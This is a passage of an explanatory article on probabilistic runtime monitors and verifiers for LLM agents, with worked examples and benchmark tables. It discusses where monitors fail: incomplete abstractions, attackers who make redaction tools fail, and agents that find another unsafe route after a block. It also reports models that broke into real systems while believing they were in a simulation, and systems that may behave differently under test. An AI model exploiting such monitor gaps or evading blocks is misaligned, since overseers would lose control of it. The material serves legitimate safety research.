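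The result also applies to only one opening text. Gross and colleagues tried replacing "player" with other words, and a male-leaning continuation was much more likely with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock". An agent also reads web pages, messages and error reports while it works. The chain would need a probability for each of these inputs, or a maximum over all of them, and nobody can list them either.

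### Learning a chain of abstract states

A monitor can track a few facts about the situation instead of the exact text. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts describe the danger: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These give at most eight abstract states.

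ProbGuard learns a Markov chain over such states from recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", so this transition gets a probability of about 0.17. A small correction gives a probability above zero to possible moves that never occurred. During a new run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

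Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model:

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

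Warnings prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe outcomes and preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks. In a driving simulator, with a threshold of 0.3, the monitor predicted every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms. The average warning time varied by scenario, reaching 15.84 seconds but falling below one second in three of them. A threshold of 0.7 extended the warning time to as much as 38.66 seconds but triggered an alarm in every safe scenario.

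These results are useful for a warning system, but they don't bound the failure probability. Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task or scenario. To be 95% confident that the household estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even then, an error of 0.1 is too large for anyone who needs to show that a failure probability is below 0.01.

More runs would not remove the main weakness, which is the assumption that the future depends only on the abstract state. Suppose the robot sometimes leaves the kitchen to fetch salt, and then fails to return in time with probability 0.01. At other times it answers the door, and fails to return with probability 0.5. If nine departures in ten are for salt, the learned chain gives every departure a risk of

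$$0.9\cdot0.01+0.1\cdot0.5=0.059.$$

If the threshold for the probability of staying safe is 0.9, the monitor does nothing, even while the robot walks to the door with a risk of one half. More recordings only bring the estimate closer to 0.059. The designer could add the fact that someone is at the door, but only if they think of it beforehand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of facts can bias the estimates and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error.

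A sound abstraction has to cover every real situation that an abstract state represents. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) does this by checking a smaller model that conservatively approximates the original. If the smaller model violates the limit, the method tests whether the original can behave the same way. In the stove example, a sound abstraction would give a departure a risk between 0.01 and 0.5, and the monitor would intervene. But computing this interval requires the original model, which doesn't exist for a language model acting in a house.

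*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP instead of a Markov chain, so the model does not fix how the agent chooses its actions. It updates the MDP while the agent works and periodically rechecks it with Storm. In one example, an agent repairs software with 14 tools, and the maximum over policies covers any order in which the agent might use them.

However, writing a fix is a single action in this MDP, whatever the fix contains. Its transition probabilities are averages over the fixes the agent has written so far. If the agent starts writing harmful fixes, the maximum doesn't change until the harm shows up in the data. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept, with states that developers define by hand, and reports no safety measurements.

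### Bounding the effects of a tool call

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call before it runs, without trying to predict what the agent will do. The monitor computes how likely the call is to break a given security rule, such as a ban on sending confidential data to outsiders, and blocks the call if this probability is above a limit.

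Most of what a command does is irrelevant to such a rule. Copying a sensitive file produces another sensitive file. Merging two files produces a sensitive one if either was sensitive. A redacted file is sensitive only if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. The uncertainty comes from classifiers that label text as sensitive or not and from tools that sometimes fail.

Suppose an agent wants to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a probability of 0.45 of containing protected information, and the second a probability of 0.25. A monitor that treats everything below 0.5 as harmless would allow the call. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message is sensitive is

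$$1-0.55\cdot0.75=0.5875.$$

But they may not be independent. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both messages are sensitive, and let $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ be the probabilities that only the first or only the second is. The classifier tells us that $p_{10}+p_{11}=0.45$ and $p_{01}+p_{11}=0.25$. The risk is therefore

$$p_{10}+p_{01}+p_{11}=0.70-p_{11}.$$

The probability that at least one message is sensitive is highest, at 0.70, if the two are never both sensitive, and lowest, at 0.45, if the second is sensitive only when the first is. If the limit is 0.6, a monitor that assumes independence would calculate about 0.59 and allow the call, even though the probability may be 0.70.

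The general method is a linear program of the same kind. Let $x$ be an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to every fact, and let $\mu(x)$ be its unknown probability. If $x_t$ is the fact that the call breaks the rule, the program solves

$$\text{maximise }\sum_{x:\,x_t=1}\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_v\le\sum_{x:\,x_v=1}\mu(x)\le u_v\ \text{ for each initial fact } v.$$

Here $\ell_v$ and $u_v$ are the known lower and upper limits on the probability of $v$. The numbers $\mu(x)$ must be non-negative and sum to 1, and assignments that contradict the rules for the tools must have probability 0. The solution is the highest risk that any correlation between the facts could produce.

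In a longer example, an agent redacts one file, merges the result with another and sends it to a supplier. The files are sensitive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Assuming independence gives a risk of 0.272, while the linear program gives 0.300. The difference can be much larger, as when an agent redacts the same file twice. Assuming independence then gives a failure probability of 0.01, but a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

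The linear program has $2^n$ unknowns for $n$ facts, or about a trillion for 40 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore replace it with a semidefinite program that uses only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They arrange these in a matrix

$$M=\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\right],$$

which is positive semidefinite for every real distribution. The rules become linear equations. For example, if fact $v$ holds whenever $u$ or $w$ does, its probability is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both hold. Rules with more than two inputs can be split into steps with two.

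Every real distribution gives a matrix that satisfies these conditions, so the maximum over all such matrices is never below the exact worst case. It can be higher because some of the matrices don't correspond to any distribution. With the constraints as printed in the paper, the bound for the two messages would be 0.80, because the constraints allow the probability that both are sensitive to be −0.10. Requiring this probability to be non-negative brings the bound back to 0.70. The benchmark results are so close to exact that the program probably enforces a similar constraint.

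For these benchmarks, Solko-Breslin and colleagues drew on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded runs of agents with other tools. They left out cases with more than 12 initial facts and rules, for which the exact linear program would have been too slow. In the table, security is the share of calls above the limit that the monitor blocked, and utility is the share of blocked calls that really were above it. Each cell gives security first, then utility, for the shell commands:

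| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Praline, an earlier sound method | 1.000 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 0.971 |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 0.600 / 1.000 | 0.702 / 1.000 | 0.636 / 1.000 |
| Yes-or-no decision for each fact | 0.716 / 0.986 | 0.702 / 1.000 | 0.939 / 0.969 |

On the other recorded runs, the semidefinite program again had perfect security, and its utility was at least 0.983. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case on average, while Praline took 1.0 second on the shell commands and 7.2 seconds on the other runs.

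Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one file is sensitive is lower than it would be if they were independent. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the monitors the information that all input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the blocks from simulation were justified at a limit of 0.2, compared with 98% of those from the semidefinite program.

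These scores measure agreement with the exact worst case, not how many leaks the monitor would prevent. The probabilities for the classifiers and the redaction tool were randomly generated. In practice, an engineer would test each tool on examples and take the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval as its failure rate.

The bound then depends on the assumption that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often, although they may know the security rule and the failure rates and may feed the agent malicious instructions. Suppose a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 300 tests, which puts its failure rate below 0.01 with 95% confidence. An attacker who finds a way of writing account numbers that the tool doesn't recognise can make it fail every time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say the assumption is justified if the tools only receive input from trusted sources or are robust to manipulation,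 and they leave it to others to determine whether real tools meet these conditions.

Risk is hard to bound tightly over long runs, even without an attacker. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 0.01 probability of being sensitive, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.63 if the files are independent, but it could be as high as 1 if they are not. Unless the monitor had more information about the correlations, it would have to block the call or ask a person.

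The method also needs a rule for the effect of every tool. Such a rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own programs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call these programs impossible to model in advance, so the original difficulty returns whenever the agent can run arbitrary code. A cautious rule could treat every output of an unknown program as sensitive, but it would block many harmless calls.

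Bensalem and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to combine different safeguards. They propose checking separately that a plan follows the user's instructions and the applicable rules, that the agent is in a situation it has been approved for, and that its movements are physically safe. If each property holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97, regardless of how their failures are correlated. Estimating those probabilities remains an open problem, because the steps of an agent's run are not independent samples and conditions change after deployment.

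A monitor that blocks unsafe actions can also leave the agent unable to finish its tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studies this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with explicit rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The agents often found another unsafe route after a block. Dantas and colleagues consider the evidence very weak because it comes from a single experiment.

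### Accepting only actions with a proved limit

A checker can control an agent without a list of its possible actions, because it only has to judge the actions the agent proposes. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, call this a *suggester–verifier* design. A powerful search, which need not be trusted, proposes an action and a proof that the action's risk is acceptable. A simple checker verifies the proof, as with a certifying algorithm, and the action runs only if the proof is valid.

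A fixed risk limit for each action is not enough, since small risks add up. With a limit of one in a million per action, the total could reach 0.01 after 10,000 actions. The conditions on a barrier certificate offer a better rule. Let $V$ be a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and let the checker accept action $a$ in state $s$ only with a proof that

$$\sum_t P(s,a,t)\,V(t)\ \le\ V(s).$$

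As with any barrier certificate, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most $V(s_0)$, whatever the search proposes.

In the job example, the values 0.06 for "working", 0.4 for "degraded", 1 for "failed" and 0 for "done" can serve as $V$. Suppose the search produces a new method that finishes the job from "working" with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to "degraded". Its expected value is 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04, which is below 0.06, so the checker accepts it. The checker rejects a faster method that leads to "degraded" with probability 0.2, because its expected value is 0.08. The bound of 0.06 holds however many actions the search produces. If the checker rejects every proposal, the agent needs a fallback that is known to pass, such as the original fast method, whose expected value is 0.052.

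This design rules out every safe action for which the search cannot find a proof. It may also rule out useful actions whose effects are hard to model, such as running a large unfamiliar program.

A powerful search also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the model underestimates the risk of one proposal in a million. An agent that proposes actions at random will rarely propose one of these, but a search that compares a billion proposals will encounter about a thousand. If ignoring the risk makes a proposal look more useful, the search will tend to choose those proposals. The checker cannot reject them, because the proofs are correct for the model it uses.

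A more theoretical limit applies when the agent proposes replacing the checker. The old checker would need a proof that everything the new one accepts is safe. If both use the same formal system, that system has to prove the statement "if this system proves an action safe, then the action is safe" for every action. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong system can prove this statement only for actions that it can already prove safe. The old checker therefore cannot give its successor general approval, although it could approve one that uses a weaker system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The obstacle doesn't affect designs in which the agent cannot change its checker.

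### The cost of a proof and the cost of a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building powerful AI systems around such guarantees. Dalrymple also set up the Safeguarded AI research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A guaranteed safe system needs a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof that the specification holds for all inputs, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, it can be an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases.

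The main argument is that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. If a self-driving car goes a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. It is also hard to rule out through testing that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently.

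The main objection is that an adequate world model is hard to build. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods, because detailed models need more data than anyone can collect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but says they "remain challenging to construct".

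Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be inexact. It may be a set of models or a distribution over them, and where feasible it should overestimate what could happen. This answers part of the objection, since a model that includes too many possibilities still gives a sound bound. But the model must also be narrow enough that some useful action can be proved safe. If the model of a delivery robot allows a person to appear anywhere at any moment, no movement is provably safe. If it assumes that nobody moves faster than two metres per second, the robot can drive, but the guarantee no longer holds when a child runs across its path faster than that. Whether there is a usable model between these extremes depends on the task, and improving the proof search doesn't change that.

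AI has made the proofs much cheaper. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 tasks that ask a language model to prove that system software written in Rust is correct. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 17% of them in the benchmark's simplest set-up. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved 94%, at an average of about $14 and 15 minutes per task. It also solved 87% of the 460 tasks that came without helper lemmas, for about $52 each. Stronger models have since replaced it. A few years ago, an agent would have needed a team of specialists to prove its plans safe, but for some kinds of software the proofs are now a minor expense.

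There is no clear sign that correct models of the world are becoming comparably easier to build. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through the observations, the memory of past states or the way the system carries out its plans. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation but broke into real systems, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

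The safety specification can also be wrong. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, language models translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof checker can't detect such a mistake because it compares the plan with the formula, not with what the user wanted.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse and whose error the agents can measure as they go. The measured error could be used to widen the intervals of an interval MDP, so that the bound accounts for it. But an agent can only measure error in situations like those it has already met, and a powerful search will often produce something new.

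The prospects for bounding failure are best where people have built the environment to a precise definition. A programming language's rules fix what each instruction does, so a verifier for Rust code doesn't have to learn a model from data. If an agent can act only through such code, on a machine with no other connections, there is much less to model, but somebody still has to make sure the machine is isolated.
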